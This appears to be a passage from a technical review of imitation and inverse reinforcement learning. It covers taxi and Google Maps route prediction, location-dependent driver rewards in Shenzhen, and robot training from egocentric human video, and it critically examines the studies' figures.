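*Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017) extends Ho and Ermon's method to address the same mismatch. Its classifier receives only some features of the body's state and no actions, and the demonstrations can come from a body whose physical properties are unknown and differ from the learner's.

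This work fits the claim best, because the mismatch is unavoidable and the recordings are still useful. But it doesn't require inferring a goal, because the engineer wants the movement itself and the recorded person's reason for walking doesn't matter.

An engineer can also supply a separate goal, so that the demonstration only has to show how to move. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) combined imitation of motion clips with goals that the user specifies, and adapted the clips to bodies of different shapes. This is a practical way to handle a reward mismatch, provided someone can write down the new goal.

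### Predicting routes

Taxi records are harder to learn from, because a GPS log shows where a cab went but not why. Ziebart and colleagues' 25 drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience and covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The researchers matched the GPS readings to a map with over 300,000 road segments and split them into trips wherever a cab had stopped for long enough.

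Even the destinations were inferred. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, that a stop to let out a passenger can look like a wait at a long traffic light.

The maximum-entropy model represented each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. It used one set of weights for all drivers and destinations. The researchers trained it on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it each trip's start and end.

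| Model | Share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-by-action model, using its cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Assuming that drivers take the fastest route already predicted most of the distance they drove, and the inferred reward clearly improved on this. The choice between the two probabilistic models made a smaller difference of about one percentage point.

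In the companion paper, the model predicted 82.6% of the distance. It had four times as much training data, information about traffic and time of day, and a separate cost for every road segment. The overall result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The companion paper also tested a method close to behavioural cloning, which counted how often drivers turned each way at each junction on the way to each part of the city. It predicted about 62% of the distance, less than the fastest-route model. More detail about the destination made the method less accurate, because most combinations of junction and destination then had few or no examples. It predicted 85.8% of next turns when it ignored the destination, but 59.3% when it divided the map into 4 million squares. The inferred reward predicted 91.0% of turns without traffic or time information and 93.2% with that information.

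This is evidence from real people that a reward can transfer better than a copied policy to new combinations of start and destination, in the same city and with the same group of drivers. Ziebart and colleagues hoped to recommend these routes to ordinary motorists, whom they expected to choose less efficient routes than cab drivers do. They didn't test whether motorists would like the recommendations.

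*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied the same approach to about 200 million road segments. It used 110 million routes for training and 10 million for evaluation, all recorded within two weeks from people using the app's navigation. A reward was also more practical than a policy at this scale, because it needs one number for each possible move between road segments, while a policy needs a separate choice for every destination. Google can compute the rewards once and then use ordinary route-finding software.

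Barnes and colleagues' algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, combines two models of how people choose routes. For the next H road segments, it treats the driver as choosing among all possible paths, as the maximum-entropy model does. Beyond that, it assumes the driver takes the best route. Setting H to 1 gives the action-by-action model, and removing the limit gives the maximum-entropy model. In their tests, setting H to 10 worked best and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy model. They suggest that people may consider many options nearby and simplify what lies further away.

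The evidence for that suggestion is weak. In nine metropolitan areas, with the most detailed reward, the action-by-action model predicted 49.9% of driving routes exactly, the maximum-entropy model 50.1% and the combination 50.3%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the figures were 55.5%, 54.9% and 55.6%. The small advantage that modelling whole paths had in Pittsburgh therefore doesn't hold consistently in these results. The form of the reward made a much larger difference.

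| Reward | Driving routes predicted exactly | Two-wheeler routes predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Inferred, weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Inferred, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Inferred, neural network plus a number for every road segment | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The worldwide driving model raised exact matches from 42.8% to 49.6%, which Barnes and colleagues report as a relative gain of 15.9%. Their 24.1% gain for two-wheelers comes only from the nine areas, though the paper's summary describes a gain of 16 to 24% "at a global scale". The overlap between predicted and actual driving routes, which gives credit for partly correct routes, improved less, from 69.1% to 72.1%.

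About half of the gain over the hand-tuned penalties came from the rewards learned for individual road segments. Some of these rewards correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. Drivers went through, so the model learned a large positive reward for that stretch. In Spokane, it learned a large penalty for a road that the map wrongly showed as open to cars. These corrections improve the app's routes, but they aren't preferences and don't apply to roads elsewhere, which makes the most accurate reward in the study the hardest to transfer to another city.

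The log may also reflect the app's own suggestions, because people who drive with navigation on often follow the suggested route. A match with such a trip is therefore weaker evidence of what the driver wanted than a match with a route the driver chose unaided.

### Rewards that change from place to place

The Pittsburgh model used the same weights throughout the city. In *Unveiling Taxi Drivers' Strategies via cGAIL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) found evidence that a driver's preferences can differ between parts of a city. They used GPS records from 17,877 taxis in Shenzhen, China, to study how drivers of empty cabs look for passengers. When they ran maximum-entropy IRL with three features separately on one driver's trips in the east and west of the city, all three preferences were reversed between the two areas.

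| Feature | East: downtown, near the driver's home | West: mainly rural |
|---|---|---|
| Late in the working day | Prefers | Avoids |
| Fast-moving traffic | Prefers | Avoids |
| Frequently visited areas | Avoids | Prefers |

Zhang and colleagues report that 90% of drivers had significantly different reward weights in different places. If so, an engineer who infers a driver's reward in the east and uses it to plan in the west could send the cab to the wrong streets.

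Barnes and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. They trained a separate reward for each region, and each reward predicted routes less well outside its own region. They interpret this as a sign of differences in local preferences.

However, the inferred weights could change while a driver's goal stays the same if the model leaves out something the driver values. Suppose a driver values each unit of traffic speed at 1 point and each unit of passenger demand at 2 points, everywhere. Downtown, demand is equally high on fast and slow streets, so a model that includes only speed infers a weight of +1. In the countryside, people gather along the slow streets, so demand falls by one unit for each extra unit of speed. A street that is one unit faster is then worth 1 point less to the driver (1 − 2 = −1), and the model infers that the driver dislikes speed.

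*cGAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the study, gives explanations of this kind. It suggests that the driver seeks slower traffic in the west because passengers are easier to find there, avoids popular areas in the east because they are congested, and works in the east late in the day because home is nearby. A driver who always wants to earn money, avoid traffic jams and finish near home would do all three. The three-feature model includes neither passenger demand nor the distance to the driver's home.

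The model of the environment may add to the problem. Zhang and colleagues assume that choosing a direction always takes the cab to the next square on the map. But a passenger may get in on the way, and the chance of this depends on the street. The dynamics should include that chance. Without it, a driver's choice of streets with many passengers can only be modeled as a liking for those streets.

There are also statistical reasons for caution. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between two sets of weights as the largest gap in any single weight. This gap would be above zero even for two random halves of the same driver's trips, so comparing such halves would show how much of the difference is noise. The reversal also comes from maximum-entropy IRL, which did badly in their later tests. Its error was about 1.5 to 8 times that of their new method, partly, they say, because maximum-entropy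 IRL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum.

Drivers elsewhere also report influences that a simple model omits. The Pittsburgh taxi drivers rated accidents, construction, time of day and sporting events above 4 on a five-point scale of influence, and none of these was among the original 22 features. In a survey of 21 students in the same city, 15 said their preferred route between the same two points depended on conditions such as rush hour or snow.

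Missing features could therefore explain the reversals, but the studies don't establish that they do. A direct test would add passenger demand and distance from home to the three-feature model, fit it again on each side of the city, and check whether the weights still reverse. If features are missing, an engineer should measure them, and one reward might then work everywhere. If preferences really differ by place, no list of road features will be enough, and the engineer needs demonstrations from the new place. Until someone finds the missing features, the inferred reward doesn't carry over under either explanation.

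Zhang and colleagues let the reward vary. Their method, conditional adversarial imitation, learns from many drivers together. It gives both the policy and the classifier the location, the driver's working hours and distance from home, and how well the driver knows the area. The classifier also learns to reject real decisions paired with the wrong driver's details or the wrong location, so it has to use this information.

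They tested it on the 3,044 drivers who earned the most per hour. For each driver, they hid 20 frequently visited squares of the map and predicted the driver's choices there. The error below is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones.

| Method | Average error in the hidden squares |
|---|---|
| Conditional adversarial imitation | 0.495 |
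| Behavioural cloning | 0.658 |
| Ordinary adversarial imitation | 0.687 |
| Relative-entropy IRL | 0.695 |

Relative-entropy IRL, which infers a weighted-sum reward, predicted choices in new squares slightly less well than cloning did. In the Pittsburgh test, by contrast, the reward transferred much better. There, the model had to reach a new destination over familiar roads, using a map that showed which roads led there, whereas in Shenzhen it had to predict where passengers would be in an unfamiliar area.

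The new method's advantage may come more from local knowledge than from a goal that transfers. It was more accurate when the other drivers in the training data had often visited the hidden squares, and when they worked in the same areas as the driver being predicted. Adding drivers helped most until there were about five. The system would lose this information if it were moved to a city with no recorded drivers.

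Inferred preferences can also change over time. In *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2019) inferred Shenzhen drivers' preference weights in different months, separating features of a driver's habits from features of the driver's profile. Among the 200 drivers whose hourly earnings had risen most, the weights on habits kept changing while those on the profile stayed the same. Experienced drivers' weights were stable.

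Pan and colleagues describe this as drivers adjusting their preferences to earn more. But a new driver may want the same income throughout and learn where to earn it. The change is useful to a company training new drivers under either explanation, but if the company wants to know what drivers value, the records of experienced drivers are probably a better guide.

### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goal

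The researchers in these studies have no true reward to check against, so they test whether the model predicts what the driver does. Ziebart and colleagues use prediction because, they say, the quality of a recommended route is hard to assess. Zhang and colleagues compare only the learned policy with the data, and argue that this is enough because their method trains the policy and the reward together.

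That argument doesn't hold in general, since the best predictor in Shah and colleagues' simulations had the least useful reward. The Google Maps study may have a similar problem. If many drivers avoid a good road because they don't know about it, the model can predict their routes by giving that road a low reward, and the app will then steer other people away from it too. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rewards their model learns don't reflect what users prefer.

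Exact matching also penalises the model for recommending a route that the driver would have preferred but didn't think of. There is no single correct route to match. For one pair of places in the student survey, no route was the favourite of more than 8 of the 21 students under any conditions, and four commercial mapping services recommended three different routes. In an earlier study of 102 drivers, cited in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, only 35% of the 2,517 trips followed the fastest route according to a popular planner.

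Games partly avoid this difficulty because they have scores. Pearce and Zhu could count kills, and Scheller and colleagues could add up rewards, without asking what the players wanted. But a score measures success at the game designer's goal, so it would not show whether a learner had correctly inferred that someone was playing to relax or to annoy a friend.

Accurately predicting what drivers will do is enough to warn them about an accident ahead, or to run a navigation app whose users want the same things as the recorded drivers. But designing a driverless cab for passengers who want speed also requires working out which parts of a taxi driver's behaviour come from thrift, habit or a mistaken belief.

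Researchers could separate these by telling drivers the true time and cost of each route before they choose, which would reduce the role of mistaken beliefs. They could also offer a route that scores highly under the inferred reward but that few people take, and see whether drivers who try it choose it again.

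## Robot trials that learn from recordings of people

A video of someone stacking plates doesn't show which motor commands would make a robot do the same. Motion capture posed a similar problem for simulated characters, but the characters could practise a movement far more often than a physical robot can. Most recent trials therefore rely on large, varied collections of video from head-mounted cameras.

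In these trials, researchers turn video of people into sequences of actions and train a model on them with behavioural cloning, without inferring a reward. They hope that a model trained on enough people, rooms and objects will learn what human and robot movements have in common.

Researchers commission some recordings by telling a person to do the robot's task. Found recordings come from people who wear a camera while doing their own work, with their own goals. Commissioning a recording removes most of the reward mismatch, but the person's body still differs from the robot's.

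### Turning video into actions

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, and Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, process their video in similar ways:

1. Estimate how the camera moves from the way the scene shifts between frames. Without this step, a turn of the head would look like a movement of the hand.
2. Locate points on each hand in three dimensions, 17 in the first study and 21 in the second.
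3. Measure each wrist movement from where the wrist was at the start of a short stretch of video. If W₀ is the wrist's position and orientation at the start and Wₜ is the same at step t, the action is W₀⁻¹Wₜ. Moving a hand 10 cm forward is then the same action at a sink or at a desk.
4. Convert the finger positions into movements that the robot's hand can make.
5. Attach a written description, such as "pick up the spice bottle".

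Kareer and colleagues skip the fourth step. Their robots have simple grippers, and it is hard to tell from video of a person's hand how far open a gripper should be, so the robots learn when to open and close their grippers only from robot recordings. Zheng and colleagues use a robot hand with 22 joints. For each frame, a program searches for joint angles within the robot's limits that reproduce the shape of the person's hand.

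Both groups then train a vision-language-action model, which predicts the next short stretch of movement from camera images and a written instruction. Human and robot recordings use the same format for wrist movements, so what the model learns from one can improve its predictions for the other.

### Gains that required varied robot data

Kareer and colleagues commissioned 14 hours of video of operators repeating four tasks while keeping their hands in view of the camera. The robot recordings covered similar tasks but lacked one element that appeared in the human recordings. The researchers further trained π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, on either robot recordings alone or an equal mix of robot and human recordings.

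| Task | Shown only in the human recordings | Robot recordings only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing ("bussing") a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs into two cartons | The rule: sort by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of trials in which the robot finished the task, and the last two give partial credit for each item in the right place. Without the human recordings, the robot placed the eggs almost at random. The average across all four tasks rose from 42% to 66%, which is less than the near doubling reported in the paper's abstract, although performance on the first two tasks did nearly double. Each figure comes from 20 to 40 trials, so the dresser's gain of 25 points has a standard error of about 10 to 15 points and is less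 certain than the larger gain on the spice rack.

These gains depended on the robot data the model had already learned from. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with less thoroughly trained starting models. Adding human recordings didn't help when the model had seen no robot data, or only a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks. On the dresser task, they didn't help at half the variety either, and may have done harm. The gains were clear at three quarters of the variety, and largest when the earlier training also included other types of robot.

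On egg sorting, more varied robot data barely improved the policy trained without human recordings, because no robot recording showed sorting. But the varied data made the human recordings much more useful. Kareer and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of human and robot images formed separate clusters after little robot training and overlapped after varied robot training. They suggest that a model trained on many robot bodies can treat a person's as another body.

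A comparison with other sources of data fits this idea. For the egg and dresser tasks, human recordings were nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the target robot, but they were less useful for the table task. Recordings from a different robot arm also helped with the table task, but they too were less useful than data from the target robot.

The human recordings helped the robot both choose the next step and carry it out. In the spice rack and dresser tasks, one part of the model writes the next instruction and another carries it out. Training both parts on human recordings worked best. When only the first part was trained on them, the second misread instructions and picked up spice bottles that were already on the tray. When only the second was trained on them, the first kept repeating "pick up spice bottle" after the robot had done so.

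### Twenty thousand hours of human video

Zheng and colleagues relied much less on robot data. They trained in three stages:

1. The model learned from 20,854 hours of human video. Most of it came from homes, shops, workshops and other everyday places, and it covered about 6,000 tasks.
2. It then learned from about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings on 344 tabletop tasks. The camera views matched, and the people wore motion-tracking gloves.
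3. Finally, it learned from robot demonstrations of the task it would perform, usually 100 of them.

To measure the effect of scale, the researchers skipped the second stage and varied the first from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. The average completion score on five real-robot tasks, which included sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe, rose from 0.30 to 0.71 out of 1.

They also measured how accurately each model predicted wrist and finger movements in human videos it hadn't seen. The error L followed the formula

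L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D),

where D is the amount of human video. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, so D must be in thousands of hours. The formula gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000.

Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Each extra hour therefore helps less as the dataset grows, although Zheng and colleagues see no evidence of diminishing returns. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, since the formula predicts zero error at about 3 million hours.

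They argue that the error on human video predicts how well the robot will perform, and it did across their five dataset sizes. But both measures improved with more data, so this doesn't establish that one could use the error to identify the better of two methods trained on the same data.

The second stage mattered most when robot demonstrations were scarce. With one robot demonstration and 100 commissioned human ones, the fully trained model scored 0.88 at folding a shirt. With the same numbers of demonstrations for each of three bottles, it scored 0.55 at unscrewing the caps. Models that skipped either of the first two stages failed.

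Finger labels were important too. When the first stage included only wrist movements, the robot did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early. Labels with fingertip positions worked better but inconsistently, and joint angles worked best. A robot with a three-fingered hand also had a success rate more than 30 percentage points higher on both tasks with the human video than without it.

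### Holding the robot data fixed

Most such studies differ in their models, robots and training budgets, so it is hard to tell how much the human video contributed. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data and training budget fixed and varied only the human data. The full human set contained about 1,850 hours, filtered from 18,000, and the smallest contained about 18 hours (1% of the full set). Every model also trained on recordings from a real two-handed robot and a simulated one.

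They tested a vision-language-action model and a world-action model, which predicts future video as well as actions. The table shows the effect of increasing the share of human data used from 1% to 100%.

| Measure | Vision-language-action model | World-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in wrist position, real robot's recordings | Down 20.2% | Down 18.8% |
| Error in wrist position, simulated robot's recordings | Down 14.6% | Down 9.6% |
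| Success at simulated tasks | 38.3% to 43.8% | 39.6% to 45.4% |

Wrist rotation and fingertip positions showed no consistent improvement. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because errors in estimating a person's hand position could hide small finger movements more easily than large arm movements, and because human and robot fingers may need different adjustments once they touch an object.

The gains in task success are small for a hundredfold increase in data. Each success rate comes from 240 trials, so the two models succeeded 13 and 14 more times. If the trials are independent, each difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, nearly as large as the gain itself. The evidence for a real effect is stronger than either result alone, because both models improved and their prediction errors also fell. The study didn't have a real robot carry out tasks.

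### Do the two scaling studies conflict?

Zheng and colleagues found that human video greatly improved robots' performance on tasks that need skilled fingers, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that it did not consistently improve predictions of finger movements. Both results can be true because the studies measured different things.

*EgoScale* measured the error on human video and combined wrists with fingers. A model can get better at predicting human fingers without getting better at predicting a robot's. The improvement might also have come mainly from the wrists, since the formula doesn't separate the two. *EgoStudy* measured the error on robot recordings and reported each part separately, so it is the better test of what transfers to a robot, though only for the amounts of data it covered.

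All the human video in *EgoStudy* came to less than the second-smallest dataset in *EgoScale*, so finger skills may need more video than *EgoStudy* had. The hours aren't fully comparable, though, because Yuan and colleagues discarded about nine tenths of their footage.

The models also started with different amounts of robot data. In *EgoStudy*, even the model with the least human video trained on about 350 hours of robot recordings. In the *EgoScale* comparison, the models had at most 100 robot demonstrations per task, so they had more left to learn from the human video.

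How the studies represented fingers may also matter. *EgoStudy* used fingertip positions, which worked inconsistently in *EgoScale*. If a person's fingers and a robot's differ in length, bending them by the same angles can put the fingertips in different places.

The finger-label experiment in *EgoScale* compared different labels for the same video, so it shows that finger information is useful, but not that finger predictions keep improving as the amount of video grows. Testing the *EgoScale* models' finger predictions on robot recordings, at each of the five dataset sizes, would address the disagreement directly.

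Human video can be more useful in early training than the same number of hours of robot data. *HumanScale* (2026) trained models on equal hours of either human video or robot data, up to 5,000, and then trained them all on the same robot demonstrations. The models that started with human video did better, especially in unfamiliar situations, though the paper calls this result preliminary. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) extended the comparison to success at simulated tasks and found that human video led to better results at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 hours. All of these models still needed robot demonstrations after the early training.

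### Planning towards the demonstrator's next state

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demo-JEPA*, don't translate the demonstrator's actions at all. Their robot infers which state the demonstrator is about to reach, then plans its own way there:

1. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers.
2. A predictor takes the robot's current image and two frames from the demonstration, one slightly later than the other. It predicts the compressed image that the robot's own camera would record after making the same progress.
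3. A planner tries many random sequences of actions in a learned model of the robot's dynamics. It keeps those that end closest to the predicted image, generates new sequences similar to them, and repeats.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan. It moves on to the next pair of frames only when it has come close enough to the current target.

Using the demonstrator's later frame directly as the target failed on every task, presumably because it shows a different arm. The predictor therefore has to learn from time-matched videos of both robots doing the same tasks.

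He and colleagues tested three groups of tasks. The robot had trained on matched videos and its own actions for familiar tasks, on only the videos for partly familiar tasks, and on neither for new tasks. The table gives average success rates, with the better of two rival methods for comparison.

| Tasks | Simulation: Demo-JEPA | Simulation: best rival | Real robot: Demo-JEPA | Real robot: best rival |
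|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 31% | 47% | 43% | 65% |
| Partly familiar | 45% | 28% | 55% | 53% |
| New | 36% | 4% | 25% | 5% |

The method did worse than the methods it was compared with on familiar tasks and much better on new ones. On the real robot, it succeeded in only 10 of 40 attempts at new tasks, but the best of the other methods succeeded in 2. When He and colleagues replaced the planner with a policy that outputs actions directly, success on the real robot rose to 65% for familiar tasks and fell to 15% for new ones. Planning therefore seems to help most when the robot has no relevant actions to copy.

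The demonstrators in these experiments were other robot arms, not people. A human hand differs far more from a robot gripper than one robot arm does from another, so the method still needs testing on videos of people.

The robot also learns less by inferring a state than it would by inferring the demonstrator's goal. Each target state is only a short way ahead, so the robot follows the demonstrator's path from state to state. A cab that learned from the taxi driver in this way would choose its own steering but still take the ring road.

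### Whose goals the recordings contain

*Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) describes two widely used collections, Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS, as recordings of daily life and unscripted kitchen work. Both are good examples of found recordings, whereas EgoDex, another large collection, contains set tabletop tasks. The studies differ greatly in how much of each kind they used.

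| Study | Recordings of people | Who chose the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | 14 hours | The researchers |
| *EgoScale*, first stage | 20,854 hours, mostly from everyday places | Probably the wearers in most cases, though the paper doesn't give their instructions |
| *EgoScale*, second stage | About 50 hours | The researchers |
| *EgoStudy* | About 1,850 hours | Mixed: 634 hours from EgoDex, about 329 from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS, 867 that the researchers collected, and some smaller sets |
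| *Demo-JEPA* | None | The researchers, who used robot demonstrators |

Kareer and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about learning from people whose goals differ from the robot's. In the egg task, the human recordings showed the correct goal, because the researchers had told people to sort the eggs by colour. The mismatch was in the robot recordings, which showed a robot packing eggs without sorting them. Kareer and colleagues leave recordings of everyday life to future work.

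Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, came closer to testing found recordings. They used 28 hours of video of people cooking naturally, without imitating a robot. The robot had six different tasks, such as stacking, pouring and handling a book. The table shows its average success rate with new objects and backgrounds.

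| Robot demonstrations per task | Robot data only | With cooking videos |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 250 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

With the videos, 250 robot demonstrations per task worked as well as 500 without them. The same 28 hours of video was used for all six tasks, so it saved about 1,500 demonstrations in total.

This result depended on unusually accurate hand positions, which Li and colleagues calculated from several cameras filming each cook at once. When they estimated the positions from the head camera alone, as most online video would require, success with 150 demonstrations fell from about 42% to 25%, which was still twice the rate without human video. The single-camera estimates were off by an average of 16 mm, even after they corrected for the hand's overall position, size and orientation. An error that large could easily hide a small finger adjustment,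 which supports one of the explanations in *EgoStudy*.

Found recordings may have the advantage of being more varied. The 28 hours of cooking recordings worked better on all six tasks than 145 hours from EgoDex, which Li and colleagues attribute to the cooking recordings' wider range of scenes. Yuan and colleagues found that training on EgoDex alone gave 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist error of training on a similar amount of mixed video, though they note that a difference in robot supervision contributed to this gap.

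But natural behaviour also made the videos harder to use. Three standard designs that had worked with commissioned recordings reached 15 to 18%, compared with 12% for robot data alone. Li and colleagues explain that these designs push the model to produce the same action whenever a person and a robot face the same scene. That is reasonable when both are doing the same task, but a cook who reaches for a bowl to whisk eggs should move differently from a robot that has to stack it. Their own model has separate components for human and robot actions.

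The experiment can't show how much of the difficulty came from the cooks' goals and how much from their bodies, because both differed from the robot's. Recording the same cooks doing the robot's tasks as they naturally would could help separate the two.

*In-N-On* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trains first on a broad collection of recordings and then on human and robot recordings of the target tasks. It calls the broad collection "in-the-wild", although most of it is EgoDex. *EgoWild2Dex* (2026) follows a similar order and ends with robot demonstrations that include recoveries from mistakes. The later, commissioned recordings appear to be worth the effort. *Ego4WAM* (2026) reports that human recordings aligned with the robot's task improved performance in unfamiliar situations and reduced the robot data needed.

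Labelling recordings with written descriptions is another way to handle differences between the person's goal and the robot's. A model trained on a clip labelled "fold the shirt" learns to fold shirts when asked, rather than whenever it sees one. A found recording can then be a correct demonstration of the wearer's task, even if the robot will have a different one. In *EgoStudy*, shortening the descriptions to one verb and one noun increased the wrist error of both models.

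A description of what someone did leaves out some of what they cared about. "Put the plate in the rack" could describe both a person who is hurrying and one who is protecting a chipped edge. "Drive to the airport" would accurately describe the taxi driver's trips without mentioning the tolls. Training a robot on recordings with such labels can therefore teach it the demonstrator's priorities along with the skill.

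Robot demonstrations of the target task can correct some of this. In *EgoScale* and in Li and colleagues' experiments, every task had such demonstrations, so the robots never had to learn the goal from the found recordings. When Cai and colleagues relied more heavily on human recordings, their robot could follow instructions to pick up objects that no robot recording had shown. It succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts, compared with 15 of 30 without human data. But it couldn't learn an entirely new behaviour from human recordings alone, and with one robot demonstration of pouring, it succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts.

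*λ₀* (2026) has since trained a humanoid robot on tasks such as closing a laptop and pulling a curtain without any robot demonstrations of those tasks. It used commissioned recordings of people performing the same tasks in a way that matched the robot's movements.
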